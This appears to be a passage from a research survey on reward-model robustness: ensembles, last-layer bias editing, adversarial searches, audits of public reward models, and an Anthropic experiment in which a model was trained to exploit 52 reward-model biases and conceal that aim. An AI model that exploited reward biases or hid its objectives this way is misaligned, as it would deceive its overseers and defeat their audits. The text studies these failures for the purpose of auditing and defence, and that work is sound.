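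An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different errors. Suppose four models score a bad answer 0 and a fifth scores it 10, while all five score a good answer 1. If the developer averages the scores, the bad answer wins by 2 to 1. If the developer uses the lowest score instead, the bad answer gets 0 and loses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this worst-case rule protects the policy as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

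Another method subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean score. With the standard deviation as the penalty, the bad answer would score 2 − 4 = −2. But among ordinary answers this penalty is mostly noise, because disagreement correlated with quality only among Adv-RM's answers (−0.70, compared with −0.05 for ordinary ones). Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is better for finding adversarial answers than for correcting scores throughout training.

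These correlations are ambiguous because the paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap between two scores and a weighted gap that depends mainly on the second model's score. If the researchers plotted the weighted gap, the −0.70 correlation may largely reflect the second model's ability to recognize bad answers.

Ensembles work better when their members have different base models. Eisenstein and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries and compared them with summaries from the unoptimized policy. Those chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models with the same base model and 90% for an ensemble of five with separately trained base models.

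Reward models in an ensemble still shared errors when they were built on separate base models. After RLHF with such an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All the members scored these changes as improvements, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well on borderline cases but underestimate it on text far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

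An attacker with the weights of every reward model in an ensemble could search directly for answers that raise the combined score. That should be harder than fooling one model. But the closest evidence is from committees of language-model judges, which an adaptive search still fooled fairly often.

### BiasReducer edits only the last layer

Retraining a reward model takes time and data, so *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tries editing a finished one instead. It changes only the last layer's weights, w. The score depends on w · h, where h is the vector that represents the answer.

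For each superficial feature, such as length, confidence or flattery, the method uses example answers to find a direction C in which h tends to move as the feature increases. It then replaces w with

w′ = w − λ · (w · C / C · C) · C.

For example, if w is (3, 1) and C is (1, 0), then λ = 1 changes w to (0, 1), and moving h along C no longer affects the score. With λ = 0.5, w becomes (1.5, 1), which halves the effect. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For each new dataset, BiasReducer selects up to four edits by measuring which features influence the scores most, without using data on which answers people preferred.

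The researchers tested five public reward models on benchmarks designed to expose biases towards such features. The table shows average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

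The largest gain only brought the models to the level of random guessing (50%). The edits did help in policy training. A Llama policy trained with one edited reward model gave less wordy and less flattering answers than one trained with the original, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of their answers almost the same (4.01 and 4.02 out of 10).

BiasReducer probably offers little protection against a deliberate search for adversarial answers. It removes a few directions from a list of thousands of numbers and leaves h unchanged. If an adversarial answer gets its high score from other directions, the edit will hardly affect that score. An attacker with a copy can also compute gradients through the edited layer as easily as through the original.

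### Did anyone attack the defended models again?

| Defence | Tests of the defended model | New attack on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Adv-RM's attack, repeated after each round | Yes, using scores; it failed after two rounds |
| Tamber and colleagues' combined training | Three searches, one using gradients | Yes; they succeeded 63% to 97% of the time |
| REFORM | Four fixed kinds of edit, then policy training | No |
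| Ensembles | Best-of-n and RLHF | No |
| BiasReducer | Three benchmarks, best-of-n and policy training | No |

Tamber and colleagues came closest to a full test, since one of their searches used the defended model's gradients, but they used standard attacks and did not design one around the defence. Bukharin and colleagues searched for attacks again after each round of training, but only with the method that had supplied the training data.

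A reward model retrained with Adv-RM may also still be vulnerable to other kinds of gibberish, even though Adv-RM failed to find more bad answers. TOMPA's scrambled text looks nothing like the answers that Adv-RM found, and nobody has reported trying TOMPA on such a model. Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training on TOMPA's own examples to future work.

Such training might not be enough. TOMPA can use a different scrambling rule for each attack, and different rules led to different high-scoring patterns, so a reward model retrained on the gibberish from one rule could still be vulnerable to another. A developer could test this by retraining on gibberish from several rules, then running a new search with a rule not used in the retraining.

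### Keeping a second reward model private

A developer could publish one reward model and use a private one to train its own policy, or to check policies trained with the public model. This would stop outsiders from practising attacks on the private model, as long as its scores were also hidden, because TOMPA needs only the scores.

There is only weak evidence that a private check would work. An unreleased NVIDIA model gave low scores to answers that fooled a public one, but those answers came from Adv-RM, which had searched for exactly that kind of disagreement.

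A private model is a useful check only if its errors differ from the public model's. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a preference dataset, then used one to train a policy and the other to measure its quality. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the reward hacking, because the two reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data.

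One study evaluated policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward models used for RLHF, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A private reward model should therefore have a different base model and different preference data from the public one.

Hidden tests for computer programs have a similar weakness. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, runs each program on visible tests and on hidden ones. A program written to exploit the visible tests should fail the hidden ones, but in three cases Claude Code used a shortcut that passed both because the test cases were poorly distributed. On problems with clear instructions, the researchers found no other cheating that passed every hidden test.

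### Are secret weights like a secret key?

The main argument against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Designs tend to leak, and a secret design gets less outside scrutiny, so its flaws may go unnoticed until an attacker finds them. By this reasoning, developers should assume that attackers will obtain a reward model's weights and make it robust anyway.

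But Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key, and a developer could publish the architecture and training method while keeping the weights secret as the key. If the weights leaked, the developer could train a replacement. Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model in only 32 GPU-hours.

The comparison between a reward model and a key is imperfect because a good key is random, so knowing one key doesn't help anyone guess another. A reward model's errors depend on its base model and training data, so an attacker could search for errors in public models with a similar origin and hope that some carry over. A replacement trained on the same data would probably keep many of the old flaws.

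Keeping a reward model private also doesn't protect it from the policy it trains. Tamber and colleagues describe that policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model, since it learns from the score of every answer it writes. A private reward model therefore has to withstand prolonged optimization even if no outsider gains access. A KL penalty does limit how far the policy can move from its starting point.

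Secrecy helps more when the developer keeps the reward model out of training and rarely consults it. A developer who repeatedly picks the policy that the private model scores highest also selects for that model's errors, as in best-of-n sampling, so frequent use would make the model a weaker check.

A company's private check doesn't protect other people who download its public reward model. Those users can train their own second reward model, with a different base model and different data, and use it only to check the finished policy.

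## What have outsiders learned by examining public reward models?

Leading public reward models give higher scores to some things people would not want, such as invented details or agreement with a user who is wrong. Their scores also reflect different values, partly because a reward model keeps some of its base model's preferences. Researchers found nearly all of this by comparing scores, and they have rarely checked whether a policy trained on those scores develops the same faults.

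### Scoring every one-word answer

In 2025, Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, so the search required about 1.8 million scores. Scoring every token is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a test on sampled answers can miss.

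One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data but from different base models. The one built on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. It also scored "sonder" highly, a recently coined word for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own. The one built on Llama 3.2 gave its highest score to "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

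To compare the reward models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website whose visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. They had the reward models score the site's roughly 7,500 items as answers to a similar question. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website. Ignoring ties, two reward models agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs, and a reward model and the website on about 65%.

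"Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, "Sports bra" for one other model, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could answer for themselves, so their disagreement with the reward models is only weak evidence that the models are wrong. The disagreement among the reward models doesn't depend on the visitors, and it shows that a developer who replaces one highly ranked reward model with another may also change what the policy learns to value.

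### "Best" and "worst" are not opposites

Christian and colleagues compared how tokens scored as answers to two questions that differed by one word, one asking for the best thing and the other for the worst. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". A reward model that treated the best thing and the worst thing as opposites would have reversed its ranking when the word changed.

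The wording also affected whether scores varied more with emotional tone among positive words or among negative ones. The researchers took each word's tone from two published word lists. For "the greatest thing ever", scores rose more steeply with tone among positive words. For "the worst thing ever", the slope was steeper on average among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this pattern.

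Labelers normally choose the better of two answers, not the worse one. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may leave reward models poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one, which matters for safety. The idea is plausible, but the study only varied the prompts given to trained models. Testing it would require training one reward model on choices of the better answer and another on choices of the worse answer.

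Reward models also gave higher scores to common words. This could be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with emotional tone held fixed. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant preference for common words.

| Question | Before adjusting for tone | After adjusting for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
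| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Tone therefore explains much of the effect for the two positive questions, but none of it for the negative one. Christian and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the base model, which learned in pretraining to give common words a high probability. They say the effect may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots, but they didn't train any policies to test this.

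### Low scores for words that name groups of people

Most troublingly, both of the models described above gave some of their lowest scores to words for groups of people, one to a word for Black people and the other to words for gay people. On the EloEverything items, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The gap was almost as large for sexual topics such as "Human sexual activity", which people ranked 45th and the models ranked 5,913th on average.

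These names of ethnic groups scored near the very bottom as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, far below where people put them. A middling score would not have been surprising, since an ethnic group is an odd answer to that question. Christian and colleagues think the cause of the low scores is safety training. If hateful answers that name certain groups make up a large share of the rejected answers in the preference data, a reward model may learn to penalize the names. They did not trace the low scores to particular training examples, but earlier research found the same problem in hate-speech detectors, which flagged harmless sentences that contained words like "Muslim".

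Some evidence suggests that the reward models penalize any mention of a group, rather than rating the group itself as bad. Christian and colleagues used gradients to search for the lowest-scoring strings of two or three tokens on the small Gemma-based model. The word "Jews" appeared in these strings both when they were scored as answers for the greatest thing ever and when they were scored as answers for the worst. A policy trained on such scores might avoid mentioning some groups even when they are relevant.

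This is still very different from the answers that chatbots write. A word that scores badly alone might have little effect on the score of a paragraph about history. The gradient search also produced some sentence-length strings, but only for a single model with 2 billion parameters, and most were ungrammatical.

### "Freedom" from Llama, "love" from Gemma

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" could have been a quirk of two small models. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. They used a dictionary that psychologists had developed to separate words about agency (pursuing individual goals) from words about communion (relationships with others).

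When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), so the groups overlap a lot. If both groups were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

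The difference was clearer among the top ten tokens, which matter most for training. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. A real preference for authority should have reversed between the two questions, as the preference for agency did.

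### Tracing the preference to pretraining

If the preference comes from the base model, it should be visible before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. They found the same split in both the chat versions and the original pretrained versions.

They also looked for the words that separate the two models most, without using the dictionary. As with ReMiss, the log ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as an implied reward. The difficulty is that the largest ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the average probability:

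½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a million and Llama gives it one in a trillion. The log ratio is −13.8, but the weighted value is only about −0.000007. If a word has a probability of 50% under Gemma and 10% under Llama, the log ratio is −1.6 and the weighted value is −0.48.

"Freedom" had the highest weighted value of the roughly 85,500 tokens that the two models share, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model with a Gemma 2 chat model. These models ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

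### What more preference data washed out

The ten public reward models had different developers and training methods, so the researchers also trained their own, changing only the base model. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from an early Skywork dataset, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

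With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. That is more data than OpenAI released with its summary model.

More data did not always remove the differences between models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the other two at the largest amount of data. Two public models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also remained very different. However, that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

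Neither "freedom" nor "love" is a wrong answer. The concern is that a developer who picks a base model for its benchmark scores chooses between them without noticing, and the people who labeled the data did not make that choice. The effect on a finished chatbot is unknown. Christian and colleagues describe the top-ten result as a meaningful difference in downstream behaviour, but they measured a difference in scores and didn't train policies on any of these reward models.

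### An automated search for biases

Studies of single words can only find preferences that a single word can express. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used a language model to look for biases in full-length answers. They define a bias as a feature that raises the reward model's score although a capable judge likes the answer less. For a feature A, they measure two quantities over pairs of answers that differ only in A:

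- R(A), the average score with the feature minus the average score without it
- J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the feature

The feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a substitute for people.

The search starts with questions on one topic, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories. Six open-weight language models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the scored answers and proposes features that might explain the differences in score. To test each proposal, a rewriting model adds the feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. Over five rounds, the search keeps the most promising proposals, generates four variations of each, and tests again.

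The target was the top-ranked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. One of its biases emerged over several rounds of questions about politics, after a sampled answer happened to contain a typo.

| Proposed feature | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

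The first two features lowered the score, so neither was a bias, but they led to one that few people would have thought to test for. The reward model gave the same text a higher score when it had three spaces between every word. Wang and colleagues found this effect for most, but not all, topics that call for conversational text.

The search also found that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a made-up quotation from an official or agency. The researchers then broadened the feature by hand to cover false details that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time. If the scores are still on the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 predicts that people would prefer the answer with the invented details 93% of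 the time.

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On new questions, 10 passed a strict statistical test for both the reward model and the judge. To pass, a candidate had to show the effect with at least two of three rewriting models, which reduces the chance that a rewriter's other changes caused it. It is debatable whether some candidates are faults, such as suggesting a mental health professional to a distressed believer in a conspiracy theory.

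### Would the search notice a bias that someone had planted?

To estimate how many biases the search missed, Wang and colleagues planted three in a reward model's scores. They added a fixed bonus to answers that began with a word like "Sure", contained section headings, or contained lists, along with random noise to imitate everything else that affects a score. They then checked whether the language model proposed the right feature.

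It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Success depended more on how common the feature was. The language model did best when many of the answers had the feature and many did not, and it could not propose a feature that no answer contained. The later rounds may help with rare features, as they did with triple spacing.

The test is less reassuring than it seems. If the language model names the right feature even when noise almost hides the bonus, it may be listing whatever stands out in the answers, such as opening phrases, headings and lists, rather than using the scores. The test also covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials per condition. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that they probably haven't missed any obvious and widespread bias, but they could easily have missed a subtle one.

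A policy might also never learn to triple its spaces, because language models almost never write that way, but it could learn to invent details, which they already do.

### Longer answers, hedged answers and mistaken users

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured a list of suspected biases in five reward models. Three were from Skywork's V2 series, one was from Ai2, and one was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, which let them separate style from correctness.

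Researchers tested for length bias using grade-school arithmetic problems. They compared a wrong solution with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. Padding should make no difference to how often a reward model picks the correct solution. The older model picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had overcorrected for the usual bias towards long answers, picked it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

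Length has less effect in ordinary use. When the researchers had each reward model score 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged about 0.10 in absolute value.

All five models penalized answers that expressed uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. Every model scored wrong answers higher without the phrase, although a wrong answer should score higher with it. When the phrase was added to the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for sounding confident whether or not it was right.

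Moving the correct answer to a different position in a list also changed how often the models chose it, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggestion from the user (in effect, "I think the answer is ...") to questions that each reward model had answered correctly without one. The table shows how often each model then gave the suggested answer its highest score.

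| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Not all of this is sycophancy. A correct suggestion from the user should leave every answer correct, but the DeBERTa model still got 40% of the questions wrong after one. Its ranking seems to change when almost anything is added to the prompt. The Ai2 model is the clearest case of sycophancy, because it almost always stayed correct when the user was right but switched to the wrong answer more than half the time when the user was wrong.

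### Do reward models favour particular writers?

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Squaring these values suggests that similarity to one model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in score ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

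These figures don't prove that the reward models respond to style, because some language models write better answers than others, and a good reward model would give higher scores to text that resembles the better models' answers. The researchers acknowledge that style and content are hard to separate here. Separating them was easier in the tests of length and uncertainty, where the content stayed the same.

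Editing the reward models' internal activity reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and order, but not those for sycophancy or style.

### Training a model to explain scores

Both of these studies describe a reward model's general tendencies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain individual scores. The language model reads a prompt and two answers, one of which the reward model scored higher, and writes short descriptions of what the reward model may have rewarded.

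The researchers tested each description by adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that score. To train the explainer on the reward model's scores rather than on how convincing a description sounded, they used DPO, with descriptions that passed both tests as the preferred examples and those that failed as the rejected ones.

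The table shows how often a description passed both tests on new pairs of answers. For the trained explainer, it gives the best of three versions.

| Reward model | Earlier method with preset features | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

If every edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of the descriptions would pass. The explainer does clearly better, but more than half of its descriptions still fail, so an auditor should treat them as hypotheses to test.

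From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six behaviours that might earn undeserved reward: padding, polishing the wording, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, sounding more assertive and stating uncertainty in precise-sounding terms. In one example of the last, an answer that predicts 70% accuracy for a model gains the phrase "with roughly 80–90% confidence", although nothing in the question supports those numbers.

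This seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalize uncertainty. The two studies examined different reward models, but the wording may also matter, since "I'm not entirely sure" makes an answer sound weaker while a made-up range makes it sound more expert. Fifty pairs are too few to show how common any of the six behaviours is. Retraining on examples of these behaviours made all three reward models harder to fool on a benchmark, though RM-Mistral-7B got most of the same gain from an equal amount of general preference data.

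### Race and gender in image reward models

Developers also use reward models to train and filter image generators. These models score a picture, usually together with its prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited six of them for demographic bias. The six include PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which were trained on human preferences.

An image generator turns random noise into a picture, so changing the noise changes the picture. The researchers kept the generator fixed and used the reward model's gradients to adjust the noise until the score rose. This should improve the picture's quality without changing who is in it.

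With PickScore, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. In a second experiment, the prompts named an occupation, such as a doctor, but no race or gender. The researchers chose noise that initially produced a person of a particular race and gender. After optimization with HPS, a classifier labeled 89.2% of the people who had not started out White as White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who started out White nearly always stayed White.

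The race classifier is a possible weakness because it uses CLIP, an image-and-text model on which HPS and PickScore were also built. Optimization might therefore have changed the classifier's output more than it changed the picture. But the published examples show visible changes, and a second set of tests without any optimization supports the same conclusion.

For those tests, the researchers scored matched pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". These two models seem to score certain faces higher regardless of the prompt's meaning, which would explain why optimization moved pictures toward those faces. VQAScore, another of the models, ranked White people highest for positive prompts but much lower for negative ones, which is closer to an ordinary stereotype.

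The reward models tended to score men higher in occupations where most American workers are men, and women higher where most are women. They also scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but not the reverse. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that CLIP-based reward models encode perceived demographics, and that using them to train an image generator can amplify the bias.

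The image study comes closer than the text studies to showing harm in finished output, because it measured how optimization changed the pictures. But it adjusted the noise for one picture at a time rather than training a generator.

### Scores reveal a bias, but data is needed to explain it

| Study | Access to the reward model | What it scored |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, 2025 | Scores; weights for strings of several tokens | Mostly single words |
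| Christian and colleagues, 2026 | Scores; also base-model weights and public preference data to find the cause | Single words |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores | Full-length answers |
| Fein and colleagues | Scores; weights for the repairs | Full-length answers for length and style, mostly short ones otherwise |
| He and colleagues | Scores; weights for the repairs | Full-length answers |
| Magid and colleagues | Scores for matched pictures; weights for optimization | Pictures |

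Outsiders could therefore have made most of the findings through a hosted service that returned scores, if it allowed enough queries. With a limit of 1,000 scores a day, the exhaustive search would have taken almost five years for a single question.

Finding out why a reward model has a bias takes more than access to the model itself. Christian and colleagues showed that the base model matters by training new reward models that differed in only one respect, which they could do because they had open-weight base models and two public preference datasets. For image reward models, Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found racial and gender preferences in the public datasets behind HPS and PickScore, which suggests that part of the bias came from the people who labeled the pictures.

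Outsiders can show that Skywork's leading model rewards triple spaces and invented quotations, but they can't check how often answers with those features were preferred in the training pairs, because its preference data is private.

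## Does publishing reward models let outsiders audit the AI systems people use?

Publishing reward models has so far helped outsiders audit the AI systems people use only to a limited extent. A public reward model shows what training with it would encourage, but the companies behind the leading assistants haven't published theirs. Even an assistant's own reward model would not fully show how the assistant behaves. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected evaluators private access to their systems. Those evaluators can learn more about the products people use, but the companies can keep much of the evidence secret.

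### The argument for publishing

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observe that developers call reward models central to RLHF's success, yet had released very few and published little about how they train and evaluate them. Lambert and colleagues call for more transparency, partly because a reward model compresses many people's preferences into one score, and it is debatable whether this can be done faithfully. Outsiders can't examine how a developer did it without access to the reward model.

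In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare auditors who can only send prompts and read the replies with auditors who have more access. With the weights, an auditor can run stronger attacks, fine-tune the model and study its internal activity. With the training data, code and internal test results, an auditor can examine how the developer built the system and design better tests. A reward model would help in both ways, since auditors could probe it as a network and use it as a record of what the developer rewarded. But Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access, not for publication, and discuss ways to give auditors this access securely.

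The case for examining rewards directly predates today's chatbots. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that an agent's goal may be much simpler than its way of achieving it. In an example they borrow from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and you can predict the destination but not the turns. They expect policies to become harder to understand as agents grow more capable, while human goals stay about as complicated as they are now.

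They also point out that a trained policy's bad behaviour doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed to find a good policy. Examining the reward can distinguish these causes, and an auditor can examine it before anyone trains a policy.

The argument from simplicity is weaker for language models, because their reward models are also language models with billions of parameters. But a reward model outputs only one number, so its preferences are much easier to measure than a chatbot's.

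### Would the right reward model predict the assistant?

The findings from an audit of a public reward model don't transfer to an assistant that a company trained with a different one. Leading public reward models rank about a fifth of the EloEverything pairs in opposite orders, so a bias in Skywork's model is weak evidence of the same bias in the reward model behind ChatGPT.

A company's reward model is also only one source of reward. Developers now train on math and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, and they use language models to judge responses against written rules. Some use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a reward model. An auditor with a company's reward model would still need to know how much of the training used it and on which prompts.

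Earlier experiments show that an auditor who examines a reward model could wrongly predict the behavior of a system that uses it. One of Huang and colleagues' judges was vulnerable to bare symbols, but the policy trained against it never exploited this, so an audit would have predicted a failure that didn't occur. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, selecting answers with reward models that scored the word "AI" low made the word more common, whereas an audit would have predicted the opposite.

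Outsiders can properly test whether an AI assistant shares a bias found in its reward model only when the developer publishes both the reward model and the assistant trained with it. NVIDIA did this with its 340-billion-parameter models.

### Wrong rewards that trained good policies

Michaud and colleagues saw the same problem in a simple game on an 11-by-11-pixel grid. An agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The researchers trained a network to predict this reward from two pictures, taken before and after each move.

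The researchers then computed saliency maps, which use gradients to show how strongly each pixel affects the output. The network mostly ignored the first picture, which is needed to locate the goal under the true rule. They guessed that the network had instead learned to output 1 unless a goal block was visible in the second picture. That rule worked in the original game because the agent covers the goal block when it gets there.

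The researchers tested the guess with handmade images. With no goal block anywhere, the model's output was close to 1 when it should have been 0. With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0 instead of 1. With many blocks, it was negative.

The audit found and explained a real error, but the error did little harm in the next test. When the researchers put goals in both corners, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, so reaching a goal still earned more than missing it. A policy trained on this reward did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The same error could be disastrous elsewhere. If the game contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it.

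The researchers also trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games. In Seaquest, the network had learned to use the score display. When they removed the display, the predictions became much noisier but could still be used to train a policy.

| Game | Score display | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
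| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

In Seaquest, the policy trained on the noisier reward came closer to the result for the true reward. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so the improvement may be due to chance, but the noise clearly didn't ruin the policy.

Michaud and colleagues explain that their tools treat all changes in the output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes does. In RLHF with a KL penalty, scale also matters, because multiplying the scores by ten changes the optimal policy as much as dividing β, the penalty's weight, by ten. An auditor of a language reward model therefore needs to know the training settings as well as the scores.

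The paper uses saliency maps and handmade inputs in small games, and warns that these methods could give engineers "a false sense of security" because they can reveal problems but may miss others. The warning applies at least as strongly to reward models for text, where an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

### A model that exploits 52 biases and hides it

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to a real audit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave in ways it had learned reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed.

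Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and published it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

1. The model read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models like chocolate in every recipe, for example, and penalize health advice that tells the user to see a doctor.
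2. The researchers sampled six answers to each prompt, and a language model counted how many biases each answer exploited. They used DPO to make the model favour the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.
3. Claude tried to make the model reveal its aim, and the researchers used DPO again to favour answers that concealed it.

The researchers held out five biases for testing by removing every second-stage training example in which one of them was relevant. The model still exploited these biases more often after that stage, apparently because it had learned a general habit of exploiting any bias it had read about. An auditor who examined only the rewards and preference pairs from the second stage would have had no reason to expect this. The information about the five biases was in the documents from the first stage, which involved no reward.

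The general habit also depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the other biases more but the five test biases less than before. They suspect that their filter let through some examples where a test bias was relevant but the answer didn't exploit it, and that this taught the model not to exploit those biases.

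### What did questioning the model miss?

Before the third stage, Claude could often get the model to explain its behavior. In one conversation, the model wrote that it gave odds as well as percentages because of a bias in the reward models used to train it. After the third stage, such admissions fell to nearly zero in sets of 100 conversations. They remained that rare even when Claude had information about the biases or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

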